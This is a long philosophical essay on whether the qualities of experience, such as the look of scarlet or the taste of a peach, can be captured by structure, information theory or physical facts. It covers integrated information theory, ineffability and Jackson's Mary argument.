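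This last argument is weak. Two sticks are alike in length because of the length each has, and a believer in intrinsic qualities can likewise say that scarlet and crimson are alike because of the quality each has. The lukewarm water example is better evidence that our senses mainly register differences. It doesn't follow that the feeling is only a difference, because the water still feels some way to each hand.

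A further difficulty is that distances alone cannot tell the four invented reds apart. Each is 3 units from one of the others, 4 from another and 5 from the third, so without the names nothing distinguishes scarlet's corner of the rectangle from maroon's, although the two colours look quite different. Removing brick red would solve the problem, because the three corners of a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 all differ. Structuralists therefore need the complete colour space to be asymmetric enough that no two qualities have equivalent places in it. Whether it is asymmetric enough is an empirical question.

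If a colour is its place among all the others, then changing any part of the colour space changes every colour in it. Fink, Kob and Lyre accept this consequence, which they call holism. For Lyre, the relevant structure includes every discrimination a sensory system *can* make, so eating your first nectarine needn't change how peaches taste. But this view implies that if you lost the ability to smell one of the lactones in a peach, lemons would also taste different to you. A structuralist can reply that the difference would be too small to notice.

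Paßler and Doerig raise a more serious problem. If we ignore lightness, colours vary along two axes, from red to green and from blue to yellow. Emotions also vary along two, from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to excited. So the activity of two groups of neurons could have the same shape even if one group dealt with colours and the other with emotions, and we couldn't tell from the shape which was which. Paßler and Doerig conclude that we have to consider where the neurons get their signals and what the rest of the brain does with them.

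They seem right to me, but this means giving up the idea that the geometry alone fixes the quality. Functionalists already define the taste of a peach by its causes, effects and interactions with other states, so the repaired view looks like functionalism with a detailed account of the geometry added.

### Using the Yoneda lemma

The neuroscientist Naotsugu Tsuchiya and his collaborators run a research programme called Qualia Structure, which collects similarity judgments and uses them, among other things, to compare one person's experience of colour with another's. According to *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* (2026), such structural research is appealing because neuroscientists have mostly looked for brain activity that distinguishes seeing something from missing it, or being awake from being in a coma, and this leaves out what the seeing is like.

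Tsuchiya and Saigo (2021), in *A relational approach to consciousness*, propose to characterise an experience, and eventually to define it, by its relations to all other experiences. They justify this with the Yoneda lemma, a theorem from category theory. A *category* consists of objects with arrows between them. An arrow from A to B and another from B to C always combine into an arrow from A to C, and every object has an arrow to itself. Roughly, the lemma implies that two objects are equivalent if they have the same pattern of arrows connecting them with every object in the category.

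Whole numbers provide a simple case. Draw an arrow from one number to another whenever the first divides the second exactly. The numbers with arrows to 6 are then 1, 2, 3 and 6. Now suppose that exactly the same numbers have arrows to some number *n*:

1. Since 6 is on the list, 6 divides *n*.
2. Since *n* divides itself, *n* must be on the list too, so *n* divides 6.
3. Two positive whole numbers that divide each other are equal, so *n* is 6.

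We have identified 6 entirely by its relations. Tsuchiya and Saigo hope to do something similar for experiences.

Nobody disputes the theorem, but what it implies about the taste of a peach depends on what the arrows represent. If they represent judged similarity, two experiences with the same arrows are equivalent in judged similarity. The theorem doesn't rule out a difference that no arrow represents.

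It also assumes that we can already tell the other objects apart. The list for 6 contains 2 and 3, and the list for 10 contains 2 and 5. Without the names, 6 and 10 have the same position, since we could swap 3 and 5 throughout the number system and keep every arrow intact. Similarly, we could identify the taste of a peach by its relations to the tastes of nectarine and lemon only if we had another way to identify those two tastes.

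Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, are enthusiastic about the programme's data, but they say that matching relations are only necessary for two experiences to be the same, not direct evidence that the experiences are the same. We can still learn things from the data that nobody could have guessed. Hendren and colleagues point out, for example, that it isn't obvious whether most people would find a dry red wine more like a sweet red or a dry white.

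### Structure inside a single experience

Hendren and colleagues work on *integrated information theory*, or IIT, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed. They too say that "all quality is structure", but they mean the structure within a single experience. On their view, scarlet looks like crimson because the two experiences have similar structures, much as two sticks are alike because of the length each one has.

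Tononi starts from the claim that every experience exists for the person who has it and is specific, unified, definite and structured. He then looks for a physical system with the same five features, expressed in terms of cause and effect. According to IIT, the parts of the brain that form such a system are the basis of consciousness, and each part of an experience corresponds to a part of the system's causal structure.

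Tononi and his collaborators have worked this out in most detail for space. People rarely think of the spread-out look of the sky as a quale. Haun and Tononi (2019), in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, argue that it needs explaining as much as the blue does, and that it is a better place to start because we can notice parts in it. When you look at a dark, empty sky, you can attend to any region of it, large or small. Haun and Tononi call these regions *spots*, and say that four properties make them feel like parts of an extended space:

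- **Reflexivity:** every spot overlaps itself.
- **Inclusion:** a spot contains smaller spots or lies within a larger one.
- **Connection:** a spot partly overlaps another, and the shared part is also a spot.
- **Fusion:** two overlapping spots together make up a further spot, with nothing left over.

*Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (Grasso, Hendren and Tononi, 2026) explains why the experience of space requires inclusion, connection and fusion among spots. A spot that included no others would feel like a point. Spots that didn't connect would be at no definite distance from each other, and without fusion, space would feel fragmented.

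The next step is to find a physical system whose causes and effects have the same four properties. Haun and Tononi simulated a row of eight units, A to H, each either on or off. Every unit influences itself and its immediate neighbours. Eight units can form 255 groups, counting single units, and they tested whether each one has causes and effects *as a group*.

Take the pair C and D when the whole row is off. The state of the pair affects the probabilities of what happens next. To measure how far the two units work together, Haun and Tononi cut connections between the pair and the units it affects, replaced the signals with noise, and calculated how much the probabilities changed. They tried every possible cut and kept the result for the one that made the *least* difference, on the principle that a group is no stronger than its weakest link. The pair's strongest effect was on C and D themselves,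 with a score of 0.081. The same procedure for causes also picked out C and D, with a score of 0.052. The pair's overall score, which they write as φ (the Greek letter phi), is the smaller of the two:

> φ = min(0.052, 0.081) = 0.052

Since this is more than zero, the pair counts as part of the structure. Units A and H are at opposite ends of the row and influence different units, so considering them separately loses nothing, and they don't count as a pair. In all, 133 of the 255 groups passed the test.

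Each group that passes corresponds to a spot. The pair C–D has its cause and its effect on the same units, which matches reflexivity. The larger group C–D–E includes that pair. The pairs C–D and D–E connect at D and fuse into C–D–E. For the feeling of time passing, Tononi's group proposes a row in which influence runs in only one direction. The cause and effect of a group then fall on different units, which the researchers match with the way each moment seems to point away from itself, towards what has just passed.

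The correspondence is impressive, but overlapping parts are common. Stretches of a ruler include, connect and fuse with one another, and presumably a ruler doesn't experience extension. Tononi can answer that the stretches of a ruler don't act on themselves as the groups of units do. That is a real difference, but it doesn't explain why a system with this kind of causal structure should experience anything.

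### Two networks that do the same job

IIT gives mechanism more importance than most functionalists would. Grasso, Haun and Tononi (2021), in *Of maps and grids*, simulated two systems that turn an eye towards a bright dot. Each has seven light receptors, four muscle units and a "brain" of seven units. Neighbouring units in the brain weakly influence each other in one system, the "grid", but not in the other, the "map".

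Grasso and colleagues ran each system 2,000 times with the dot starting at the edge of its view. Both usually centred the dot within 50 time steps, and their median performance was indistinguishable. Their responses to a moving dot were also nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.97. Yet only the grid has the overlapping causes and effects that IIT identifies with felt space. If the theory is right, a creature whose brain was structured like the map could follow the dot as well as we do without experiencing it as located in space.

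The two systems match only on a coarse description. A finer one that included the effects of the brain units on each other would distinguish them, just as a list of steps distinguishes Tye's two ways of multiplying 7 by 6. A functionalist might raise this as an objection, but would then have to explain why these particular inner effects matter to experience when they make almost no difference to what the creature does.

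Grasso, Hendren and Tononi predict from IIT that altering a brain's causal structure should alter the person's experience even when brain activity and behaviour stay comparable. Failure to find this would count against the theory. Haun and Tononi predict that new connections among neurons should warp the space a person sees even if the neurons' activity doesn't change. One test involves people with a blind area caused by damage to the visual cortex. If IIT is right, the space around the gap should look distorted, as if the gap's edges had been sewn together. Researchers are testing this in INTREPID, a collaboration between supporters of rival theories.

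Paßler and Doerig object that IIT makes experience depend on things that could never show up in anyone's report. A silent neuron still belongs to the causal structure because it could have fired. Blocking it from firing would change the structure but not the signals that produce the person's words. Removing an unused connection, or adding a loop of neurons that affects nothing outside itself, would do the same. Since we learn about other people's experiences mainly from what they report, nobody could check whether such changes affected experience.

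The prediction about blind areas avoids this problem, because people can tell an experimenter that two points look too close together. But that report is itself a change in behaviour, and the more strictly an experimenter keeps behaviour the same, the less they can learn. For a fair test, "comparable behaviour" has to mean something like equal success at following a dot, while people's judgments of distance are free to vary.

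### What IIT offers for scarlet and peaches

So far, IIT has no worked-out account of the look of scarlet or the taste of a peach. Its supporters suppose that each quality corresponds to a *kernel*, the structure of causes and effects in a small, densely interconnected group of neurons. In August 2026, Hendren and colleagues wrote that the colour kernel "is just a placeholder for now". They said only that one could imagine a similar procedure for finding the structures for tastes and smells. The same month, Grasso, Hendren and Tononi described the account of these qualities as a proof of concept rather than a complete explanation.

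Nobody can notice parts in scarlet as they can in the sky, so Tononi's group plans to work from the brain to the experience. Researchers would identify the neurons responsible for colours, calculate the kernels of simplified models of those neurons, and check whether the kernel for scarlet is more like the one for crimson than the one for turquoise. They could then compare the results with the similarity judgments of the Qualia Structure programme. For now, the calculations are too demanding for realistic systems. There may also be several ways to line up two kernels, so researchers might match colours by brightness, say, when they meant to match by hue.

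If the plan succeeded, it would explain why scarlet looks more like crimson than like turquoise. It would be harder to show that it explained how scarlet itself looks. The account of space is persuasive because we can compare parts of the causal structure with parts we notice in the experience, but we notice no such parts in scarlet. Tononi's group expects what holds for space, time and objects to hold for colours too. But the group chose to study space, time and objects because people can notice structure in them, so those cases are a poor guide to qualities in which people notice none.

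### Newman's problem

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised an objection that threatens both kinds of structuralism. Russell had claimed that we can know only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that we would then know almost nothing about it, because any collection with the right number of things can have any given structure.

Suppose a kitchen drawer contains a key, a spoon and a stamp. In mathematics, a relation is just a list of which things go together, so we can define one by writing it down:

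- key and spoon: 3
- spoon and stamp: 4
- key and stamp: 5

With this relation, the contents of the drawer have the same structure as scarlet, crimson and maroon. So if someone says only that *some* relation gives three qualities this structure, we learn only that there are three qualities.

Lewis's definition of the taste of a peach doesn't have this problem, because it keeps the word "causes", and listing a key and a spoon together doesn't make the key cause the spoon. Structuralists must also say something about what their relations are, as well as what pattern they form.

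Russell replied to Newman that he hadn't really meant what he had said, and that he had always assumed we are directly aware of some relations in space and time. Lyre uses this idea to explain how brain states can represent the world. If someone taps your arm in two places, one after the other, signals travel along two separate nerve fibres in the same order. The brain receives the order and separation of the taps, though not the pressure itself. Lyre thinks other qualities are connected to the world because the senses overlap. For example, you can feel a sugar cube on your tongue as well as taste it. But as Kleiner points out in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, this answer concerns what a person's brain can represent, not what a scientist means by saying that experiences have a certain structure.

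Lewis suggested counting only *natural* relations, and Chalmers has applied the idea to consciousness. Looking alike is presumably a natural relation among colours, while the list for the drawer is not. Kleiner objects that scientists' ideas about what is natural change over time, and that we may need something besides structure to determine which relations are natural.

Kleiner prefers to tie each mathematical relation to something in the experience. When you see scarlet next to crimson, you experience their similarity as well as the two colours. If the colours change, Kleiner requires the experienced similarity to remain if the new pair still stands in the mathematical relation, and to disappear if it doesn't. An arbitrary list of colours would fail this test, because nothing in the experience would appear or disappear depending on whether the colours were on the list.

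This rule is sensible for scientists who want their maps to describe experience. It is less useful to someone who thinks a colour is nothing but its place in a structure, because those who follow the rule assume experienced colours and similarities and then find mathematics that fits them.

Kleiner argues that IIT has the problem too. IIT's supporters can in principle calculate a mathematical structure from a description of a physical system, but they have no general instructions for translating that structure into an experience. They can ask people what they are experiencing, but for an animal without language they have only the mathematics. Chalmers calls this IIT's Rosetta Stone problem.

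Hendren and colleagues reply to Newman that each quality has its own internal structure, so the relations between qualities aren't arbitrary. But an internal structure also consists of parts and relations, so we can raise Newman's objection again about those. Tononi's group could give a better answer, that the relations are causal. An experimenter can cut a connection in the row of eight units and see what changes, so the structure is more than a list that someone has written down. This makes the physical structure definite. But to conclude that it is an experience of space, rather than a different experience or none, we would still have to accept the correspondence that Tononi's group conjectures between causal structures and experiences.

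## Does failing to put a taste into words show that something is left out?

A map of colours has a place for every shade that people can tell apart. Hardly any of these shades have names, and people couldn't use names for them reliably, because they can't remember a shade well enough to distinguish it from its neighbours. The philosopher Diana Raffman drew attention to this in 1995. Metzinger and Walde, in *Commentary on Jakab's Ineffability of Qualia*, illustrate her point with two shades called turquoise34 and turquoise35. Someone who sees both samples together can tell that they differ, but if they see just one of them again after a short break, they can't say which it is. The only exceptions are pure red, yellow, green and blue.

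Metzinger and Walde conclude that we can't think about most of the finest shades of colour, let alone talk about them. They argue that to think about turquoise34 as that particular shade, a person would need a concept they could apply again when the shade reappeared, and nobody can form one. People can still attend to the shade while they are looking at it. This makes evolutionary sense, because an animal choosing between ripe and rotten fruit has to notice small differences on the spot, but storing every shade it saw would burden its memory for little benefit. Something similar probably happens with flavour. You may notice that one peach is slightly sharper than the last, but be unable to tell next summer whether another peach is equally sharp.

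So people's lasting concepts leave out much of what they can notice, but a scientific description need not. Metzinger and Walde think that brain measurements could show that today's shade is the same as yesterday's when the viewer can't remember well enough to tell. A neuroscientist's description of the shade turquoise34 might then be more precise than any the viewer could give.

### Is "that shade" a concept?

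*Conceptualists* hold that people experience only what they have concepts for. They can answer Raffman that a person looking at turquoise34 does have a concept of it, which the person expresses by saying "that shade". This is called a *demonstrative* concept because it works by pointing. Abath explains in *Nonconceptual Content and Recognitional Capacities* that if someone sees the shade red25, such a concept must apply to red25 and to none of the reds next to it.

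Pointing may not be so precise. Suppose three reds differ so slightly that the first looks the same as the second, and the second looks the same as the third, but the first and third look slightly different. You point to the second and think "that shade". If your concept covers everything that looks the same as your sample, it covers both the first and the third, which you can see are different shades. Pelling, in *Conceptualism and The (Supposed) Non-Transitivity of Colour Indiscriminability*, argues that we can have demonstrative concepts of colours only if such a series is impossible. Most philosophers have assumed that it is possible, though Delia Graff has argued that it isn't.

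Philosophers also disagree about whether a concept such as "that shade" has to last after the sample is gone. Once you look away from a specific shade, such as turquoise34, you can no longer tell whether a new sample is "that shade". If having a concept means being able to recognise what it applies to, you had no concept of turquoise34 even while you were looking at it.

Even if "that shade" expresses a concept, it describes very little. If you say it over the phone, your listener learns nothing about the colour. The phrase works for you because you can see the colour, so it can't show that words capture what colours look like.

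A conceptualist could instead deny that experience is as fine-grained as Raffman supposed. Raffman objected that turquoise would then look less definite than pure red, for which people have an exact concept, and it doesn't seem to. Mandik (2010) replies in *The Myth of Determinate Phenomenology* that one colour looks darker than another only to someone who applies the concept of being darker. Mandik argues that, likewise, one colour looks more definite than another only to someone who applies the concept of being more definite, and people ordinarily don't apply that concept.

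The reply is hard to refute, because the side-by-side test shows only that people detect a *difference* between the two turquoises. As Papineau pointed out, they might do this without an exact response to each one. So the test doesn't show that an experience of a single shade contains all the detail people can detect by comparison.

### How much a word loses

Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Sources of richness and ineffability for phenomenally conscious states*, use the mathematics of information to explain why experiences are hard to put into words. They measure information in *bits*, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The *richness* of an experience, written H(X), is the average number of bits needed to specify which of its possible states a person is in. Its *ineffability* is the number of bits still missing once someone has heard the description Y:

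> H(X|Y) = H(X) − I(X;Y)

The last term, I(X;Y), is the information that the description and the experience share. If the description rules out nothing, this term is zero and the whole experience is ineffable. If the description leaves only one possible experience, the ineffability is zero.

Suppose, for example, that a person can see a million colours, all equally likely. Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish 1,048,576 possibilities, so specifying one colour takes slightly less than 20 bits:

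> H(X) = log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9 bits

Now suppose that the person describes what they see with one of the eleven basic English colour words, such as "red" or "brown", and that each word covers an equal share of the colours. A word then carries log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, so the loss is:

> H(X|Y) ≈ 19.9 − 3.5 ≈ 16.4 bits

Without the rounding, the loss is closer to 16.5 bits. A listener who hears "red" still has about 91,000 colours to choose from. English colour words don't cover equal shares of the colours, so the average loss is slightly larger, but people can reduce it by saying "dark brownish red".

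Ji and colleagues argue that much of the loss happens before anyone speaks. To report an experience, a person first has to hold it in *working memory*, the short-term store used to keep a phone number in mind while dialling. Many neuroscientists think working memory relies on *attractors*, patterns of activity that a network of neurons settles into and tends to stay in. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom, and you can't then tell where it started. Similarly, many different patterns of activity can lead to the same attractor, so the attractor carries less information than the activity that led to it.

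Ji and colleagues describe an artificial network that had to remember whether the latest signal on each of three channels was +1 or −1. The trained network had developed eight attractors, one for each possible answer. They also cite a study of hearing in mice, in which small groups of neurons had only one, two or three patterns of response, with abrupt jumps between them. A computer program could identify sounds with 86.2% accuracy from these patterns alone, and with 87.3% accuracy from the full detail of the neurons' activity. So a brain can discard much of the detail and still keep most of what it needs to tell one sound from another.

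The theory also explains how people can know they have lost something. In a 1960 experiment, George Sperling briefly showed people a grid of letters. They could report about four letters from whichever row he then asked for, but not the other rows, and they insisted they had seen more. Ji and colleagues suggest that working memory kept the letters of that row, a summary of the grid, and an estimate of how much the summary left out. If so, people are right when they say they saw more than they can report. Researchers still disagree about whether people consciously experience the details they can't report, and *From structure to experience* describes the evidence as contested. Ji and colleagues designed their account to work whether or not they do.

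The account is mostly theoretical, and Ji and colleagues don't measure H(X) for any real experience. But it assumes only that brains hold far more information than sentences do, which is hard to doubt.

### Too much detail or too little structure

In *Qualia Disqualified*, Dennett used a torn Jell-O box to explain why we fail to put a taste into words. The trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who were executed in 1953 for spying for the Soviet Union, revealed that they had used such a box as a password. They tore the cardboard in two and gave the pieces to two people who would later need to recognise each other. Each piece was an almost perfect detector of the other, because nobody could have made another edge to match it. The trick works only if the edge is too complicated to describe, since a good enough description would let an impostor make a copy. The only practical way to specify the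 shape a piece detects is to hold the piece up and say "the shape that fits this".

Dennett thinks that colours are hard to define for a similar reason. Fruit evolved to be visible to the animals that spread its seeds, and those animals evolved to see it. The eye therefore detects a jumble of surface properties that have little in common except their effect on creatures like us. Dennett imagines a critic called Otto who complains that this doesn't explain why pink should look like *this*. Dennett answers that Otto is at best pointing to the state by which he detects pink, like someone holding up a piece of the box, and that there is no further quality for him to point to.

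The image works well for the property that the eye detects, but Otto was asking how that property looks. The difficulty with the box is also only practical, since a modern scanner could record the torn edge and a machine could cut a matching piece. A complete description of someone's nervous system might similarly tell an engineer how to build another taster. Physicalists would expect the copy to taste peaches as the original does. They needn't expect the same of someone who only reads the description, just as reading about the torn edge doesn't turn the reader into a piece that fits it.

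The philosopher Zoltan Jakab proposed almost the opposite explanation, that simple qualities are ineffable because they have too little structure. As Metzinger and Walde describe his reasoning, we can use words to tell people how to combine things they already know, which is why "imagine a blue triangle" works for anyone who has seen blue and knows what a triangle is. Orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow, so we can at least describe it that way. Pure red doesn't look like a mixture of anything. On Jakab's view, an experience of pure red just signals that something red is there, and it has no parts that a sentence could match.

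Metzinger and Walde reply that more structure wouldn't help. If red turned out to consist of two simpler experiences, we could tell someone that red is a mixture of the two, but they would still need to know what each one was like. The same problem would arise if those experiences had parts too. Metzinger and Walde argue that we could express only the structure at every level. Jakab could answer that this supports him, because the description fails exactly where there is no more structure to describe. Structuralists would reject the assumption that there is something besides structure to express.

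Metzinger and Walde have a better objection to the idea that pure red is a self-contained unit. If red light of a single shade fills a person's whole field of view, the colour fades. After three minutes, about 80% of reports describe a field with no colour. In one study, 5 of 16 observers temporarily stopped seeing altogether. People apparently need some contrast to keep seeing red, so the experience of red depends on its surroundings.

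Jakab's view resembles Locke's idea that a taste is too simple to define, and Dennett's resembles Leibniz's idea that it is too complicated. Both could be right about different stages of the same process, since a complicated cause can have a simple effect. In either case, people would struggle to describe the taste even if it were entirely physical.

### Smells that some people can name

The difficulty also depends on the speaker's language. English has many words for colours but few for smells, and English speakers usually describe a smell by naming something that has it, such as a banana. The Jahai, hunter-gatherers in the rainforest of the Malay Peninsula, have about a dozen words for kinds of smell. One covers various flowers and ripe fruit, perfume, soap and the bearcat, an animal said to smell like popcorn. Another covers petrol, smoke and bat droppings.

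Majid and Burenhult (2014), in *Odors are expressible in language*, tested whether these words make smells easier to describe. They asked ten Jahai men and ten American men of similar age to name 12 smells and 80 colours in their own languages. The Americans agreed with one another much less about smells than about colours, and their descriptions averaged 66 letters for smells, compared with 14 for colours. One of them, given cinnamon, struggled through several sentences before settling on "Big Red gum". The Jahai agreed about as well on smells as on colours, and their descriptions averaged about five letters for both, even though the smells were familiar to English speakers but not to the Jahai.

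Twenty people is a small sample, but *Olfactory language and abstraction across cultures* (Majid, Burenhult and colleagues, 2018) found an even larger difference between 30 Jahai and 30 Dutch speakers. This time the smells were 37 individual compounds, which have no single obvious source.

| | Jahai speakers | Dutch speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Different responses | 22 | 707 |
| Responses using a word for a kind of smell | 99.5% | 2.2% |
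| Average time before answering | About 2 seconds | More than 13 seconds |

The Dutch speakers mentioned flowers, ammonia and manure, and one described food that tastes good but stinks "in the pot at granny's". Their more varied descriptions wouldn't have helped a listener much, because the speakers often used different words for the same smell.

Majid and colleagues also filmed people's faces and compared the expressions that began within two seconds of each smell reaching them. The smells that made Jahai speakers frown or tighten their eyelids tended to have the same effect on Dutch speakers, though the match was weaker for smiles. This suggests that the two groups found similar smells pleasant or unpleasant before they started looking for words. It doesn't show that the smells were alike to them in other ways, since two people can smile at a smell they experience differently.

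The Jahai used their general words for fragrant smells to describe one of the 37 compounds, a lactone with a peachy smell. Those words are quick to use and other speakers understand them, but they cover many smells besides peach. The Jahai are therefore much better than English or Dutch speakers at saying what *kind* of smell something has. Their success shows that some people find smells easier to talk about than Europeans do, but it doesn't show that any language could convey the smell of a peach to someone who had never smelled anything similar.

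Training may help people distinguish parts of an experience that they previously could not. Churchland (1985), in *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States*, compares a child at a concert with the same person forty years later, conducting the orchestra. The child hears a single mass of sound, while the conductor hears chords and the separate voices that make them up. A wine taster who knows some chemistry can divide what most people call the taste of red wine into fifteen or twenty elements, including tannin, acid and several sugars. Churchland argues that people also learn to observe their own minds, using whatever concepts their language gives them. With enough neuroscience and practice, we might notice the firing rates of particular nerve pathways as directly as a musician notices a chord.

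These are illustrations rather than experiments, and the idea that someone could notice firing rates is only speculation. But the conductor shows that an experience can seem to have no describable parts just because a person hasn't learned to pick them out. Describing these parts to other people is harder. According to Majid and Burenhult, even professionals in the flavour and fragrance industry mainly describe smells by their sources, and people without their training often misunderstand what they say.

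### A description that loses nothing

Words may fail because they lose information, but a description that lost none could still fail to convey an experience to someone who has never had it. By the measure in the formula, a description loses no information if it leaves no doubt about which experience the person is having. Eleven colour words used in strings of six would give 11⁶ = 1,771,561 combinations, enough for each of our million colours to have its own. The string for scarlet would lose no bits for anyone with the codebook, but a person who had always been blind would learn nothing from it about how scarlet looks.

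Ji and colleagues recognise this problem. Suppose Bob thinks of Beethoven whenever Alice talks about tennis, and at no other time. Bob's thoughts then show exactly when Alice is talking about tennis, but they are nothing like hers. For communication between people, Ji and colleagues therefore prefer a measure based on the work of the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. It is the length of the shortest computer program that could reconstruct Alice's experience from what Bob has to work with. If Bob's brain is like Alice's, a short program may be enough. If he has been blind from birth and she is describing red, the program may have to be very long. Its length would still be finite, so they conclude that experiences are describable in principle, even to a listener who knows nothing.

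This conclusion depends on treating an experience as something like a list of numbers that the state of the brain fully determines. The program has to print that list. Someone who thinks the taste of a peach is more than any list of numbers will say the program prints everything except the taste. Ji and colleagues say only that their model makes progress and may not settle every question about the explanatory gap.

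*Grounded Computation & Consciousness* (2024) presents the opposing view, that qualities are related to one another but these relations don't fully describe them. Le makes a related point about explanations of ineffability. A scientist might show exactly where description fails when someone tastes an apple, yet still not describe the taste itself.

Physicalists who accept the explanatory gap can agree that the reader of a perfect description might not know the taste, but they would add that the description is still about the taste and leaves out no fact about the world. Structuralists would go further and say that if the description captured all the relevant structure, it would specify the taste completely. Anyone who still felt that something was missing would, on their view, be noticing only that they weren't eating a peach. Illusionists can use Ji and colleagues' account to help explain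 why people believe in indescribable qualities.

*Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) proposes that the hard problem itself comes from lost information. The optic nerve carries tens of millions of bits per second, but people can consciously report a few hundred at most. According to the paper, people want others to understand them, so the constant loss makes them uneasy, and they express this unease as puzzlement about consciousness. This seems to me to explain too little. Nobody can describe a crumpled sheet of paper well enough for a listener to fold another exactly like it, yet people don't wonder whether its shape is physical. A plain, steady pain has much less detail than the crumpled sheet, but philosophers find it just as puzzling as the taste of a peach.

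Ineffability can prove little for either side, as the idea of zombies shows. A zombie, which is physically identical to a person but has no experiences, would have the same attractors in its brain, lose the same number of bits between senses and speech, and say that the taste of a peach is beyond words. Dualists who accept that physical causes fully explain what people say therefore can't treat such statements as evidence of something nonphysical. But because the loss of information would explain the zombie's statement equally well, that explanation can't show that there is nothing more to the taste than the information in the brain.

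## Could a person with all the facts know the taste before tasting?

A codebook for colours contains only labels, so a blind reader couldn't learn from it how scarlet looks. A complete physical account of seeing would contain far more, but the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson asked whether even that would be enough to learn how scarlet looks. His argument began as a lunchtime talk. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist*, the psychology department at Monash University had heard that he was one of the few dualists left and invited him to explain why.

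### Mary and Ida

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, Jackson (1982) imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has to study the world from a black-and-white room through a black-and-white television. She specialises in vision and eventually knows every physical fact about what happens when people look at ripe tomatoes, including which wavelengths reach the eye and how the brain then produces the word "red". Jackson counts facts about functional roles as physical too, so Mary has a complete functional description as well as a mechanistic one. Jackson thought it obvious that she would still learn something when she was let out and saw a tomato.

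He set out the argument most carefully a few years later, in *What Mary Didn't Know* (Jackson, 1986):

1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. But her knowledge of them is still incomplete, since she finds out something more about them when she leaves the room.
3. So there are truths about other people that the physical account leaves out.

Jackson's argument is about other people because Mary doesn't experience red herself until she leaves the room. Before then, there are no facts about her own experience of red for her to miss, and a physicalist can agree that she learns about it as it happens. But other people were seeing red all along, and Jackson thinks she will realise that she had been unaware of something about them.

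Jackson claims that while Mary was in the room, she didn't know what seeing red was like. He doesn't claim that she couldn't have imagined it. He also doesn't think she was just slow to work out what followed from her physics. He doubts that anyone in her position would look at the tomato and say that a few more inferences would have told her what seeing red was like.

He says that the same argument works for taste. Suppose that a physiologist called Ida has lived since birth on a liquid with no taste or smell. She knows all about the lactones and esters in a ripe peach, the receptors they bind to, the brain activity that follows, and the second bite. The argument then runs:

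1. Before her first peach, Ida knows every physical fact about the people who eat peaches.
2. When she bites into one, she learns something about what those people were tasting.
3. So there is something about what they were tasting that the physical facts leave out.

If Ida had grown up on apricots and nectarines, she might have been able to imagine the taste of a peach before trying one, as Hume thought a man could supply a missing shade of blue. Jackson says this wouldn't help the physicalist, because if physicalism were true, Ida would already know the taste and wouldn't need to work it out from others.

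Jackson preferred this argument to the one from zombies, because some people sincerely deny that zombies are possible, and he found it much harder to deny that Mary learns something. His other example was Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups that look as different to him as yellow and blue do to us. Jackson thinks that if surgeons could give everyone a visual system like Fred's, people would be excited to find out at last what he had been seeing, even if they already had all the physical information about him. The example is less fanciful now that vision scientists have shown a few people a colour, "olo", that no ordinary light produces.

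The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* identifies nine controversial assumptions behind the argument. Three are that the complete physical truth is available to Mary in her room, that she learns something when she leaves, and that what she gains is information. Physicalists who rely on phenomenal concepts say that she learns an old fact in a new way. Others deny that she learns any fact.

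### Does she only gain an ability?

Someone who knows all the physics of bicycles and then learns to ride one gains an ability rather than another fact about bicycles. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow thought Mary's case was similar. On their view, she already knew all the facts, but she gains the abilities to recognise red by sight, imagine it and remember it. The same would be true of Ida, who can now recognise a peach with her eyes shut and recall its taste in winter.

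Tye objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that people can know what an experience is like without having these abilities. While you look at a rose of the exact shade red-17, you know what it is like to see that shade. But you couldn't tell it from red-18 tomorrow, for the same reason people can't remember turquoise34, and you couldn't imagine that exact shade either. A supporter of Lewis might say that you have a briefer ability, to attend to the shade while it is in front of you. It is hard to see how this ability differs from being aware of the shade.

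*Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* argues that the reply reverses the order, because people need to know what an experience is like before they can acquire the abilities. Ida can remember the taste of a peach because she has found out what a peach tastes like. The paper leaves open whether what she found out was a fact.

Jackson tried to show that a person learns a fact when she first tastes something, rather than only gaining the ability to imagine the taste. Suppose that Ida once heard a lecture on whether we can know about other people's minds. After her first bite, she says that she now knows what everyone else has been tasting. Then she remembers the lecture and wonders whether she is generalising wildly from one case. Her ability to imagine the taste doesn't change while she worries, so Jackson concludes that she is worrying about whether she has learned a fact about other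 people.

Lewis could answer that Ida is wondering whether what she now imagines is accurate. But it can be accurate only if it matches something about other people. A physicalist may well be right that this is a brain state Ida had known about for years, but then she has gained more than an ability. She has a new way of thinking about that brain state, and Lewis's reply has become the one about phenomenal concepts. Jackson admitted that he couldn't prove that Mary learns a fact, and claimed only that his premises were highly plausible.

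### Does she only become acquainted with the taste?

Bertrand Russell distinguished knowing facts about a thing from being directly aware of it, which he called *acquaintance*. Some philosophers think that acquaintance is all Mary gains. In Earl Conee's version, which *Knowledge argument* summarises, knowing an experience means being familiar with it in the most direct way possible, which is to have it. On this view, Ida already knew every fact about the peach's taste, and biting into the peach acquainted her with that taste, which no book could have done. This reply accounts for red-17 better, because acquaintance with a shade can end as soon as you look away.

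The philosopher Paul Churchland made a related objection, that Jackson was using "know" in two senses. Jackson replied that what matters is how much Mary knows, whatever kind of knowledge it is. This reply has some force, because Ida can now think "people who eat peaches taste *this*", and that thought, unlike the mere experience of a taste, can be true or false. Conee could say that the thought is true because of a fact she already knew, but he would again be saying that she has learned an old fact in a new way.

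It is also unclear what acquaintance is. Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, explains that defenders of acquaintance usually assume it can't go wrong, so anyone who has an experience automatically knows what it is like. To show what happens without this assumption, Shabasson imagines a chamber with two settings. The first puts you in agony for ten minutes, but the agony seems to you to be intense pleasure. The second gives you intense pleasure that seems to be agony. Most people would surely choose the first setting. But then what the ten minutes are like depends only on how the experience seems to you, not on the "agony" itself.

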